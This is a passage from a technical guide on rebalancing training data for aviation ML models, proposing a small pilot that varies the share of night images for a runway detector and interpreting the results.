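All of this evidence comes from images, text and patient records. *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems* (Wittkopp, 2024), a thesis somewhat closer to engineering, describes a program that finds the causes of computer failures and balances its training data to improve performance on rare failures. The program placed 90–98% of the relevant log lines among its top ten candidates, but that result also depended on other parts of the method.

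Balancing may work differently for guidance and design models. Many of them predict a quantity instead of choosing between answers, and their data often has too few examples of a physical effect, such as two air streams meeting. Giving those few examples extra weight is unlikely to teach a model the effect. A guidance policy also influences which conditions it encounters next, so conditions that are equally common in training may not be equally common in flight.

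### A pilot that varies the mixture

Because the effect of a larger share is hard to predict, a team should measure it before paying for a balanced dataset. Suppose the developers of a runway detector have 9,800 day images, 200 night images and a pretrained network. They could proceed as follows:

1. Set a limit for the night error and decide how much extra day error is acceptable. If there were no night images at all, they would have to collect or simulate some, or exclude night from the operational design domain.
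2. Set aside 100 night images and several hundred day images for testing, taken from runways that do not appear in training.
3. Build training sets of 200 images each, with 0, 20, 50 and 100 night images.
4. Train five copies of the network on each set with different random seeds, and record the day and night errors separately.
5. Train five more copies on 100 day images alone. Comparing them with the copies trained on 200 day images shows how much the loss of day images costs.

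The pilot takes 25 short training runs. With 100 night test images, the standard error of each night error rate can be as high as five percentage points, so the pilot can detect only large effects. The next step depends on how the errors change as the share of night images rises.

| Night error | Day error | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Keep the mixture and check the labels, the camera and the model's inputs |
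| Falls steadily | Hardly changes | Collect more night images, and balance the existing ones meanwhile |
| Falls, then levels off | Hardly changes | Use the smallest share that gives most of the benefit |
| Falls | Rises by a similar amount | Add an input or use a more flexible model before changing the mixture |

The team should not read an exact ratio from such a small experiment. Alloula and colleagues warn against precise targets such as 35:65, and the recommendations from Rolf's scaling law varied greatly between pilot samples. A range such as 20–40% night images is more realistic.

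Undersampling is a sensible first method to try on the full-size model because it is fast and needs little tuning. If it discards too much data, the team can try reweighting with early stopping, or retrain only the last layer. The team should choose between the versions by their night and day errors on validation images, then test the chosen version on night images not used to choose it. The pilot's result may not hold for the full-size model, because a 10% share means 20 night images in the pilot but 1,000 in a dataset of 10,000.
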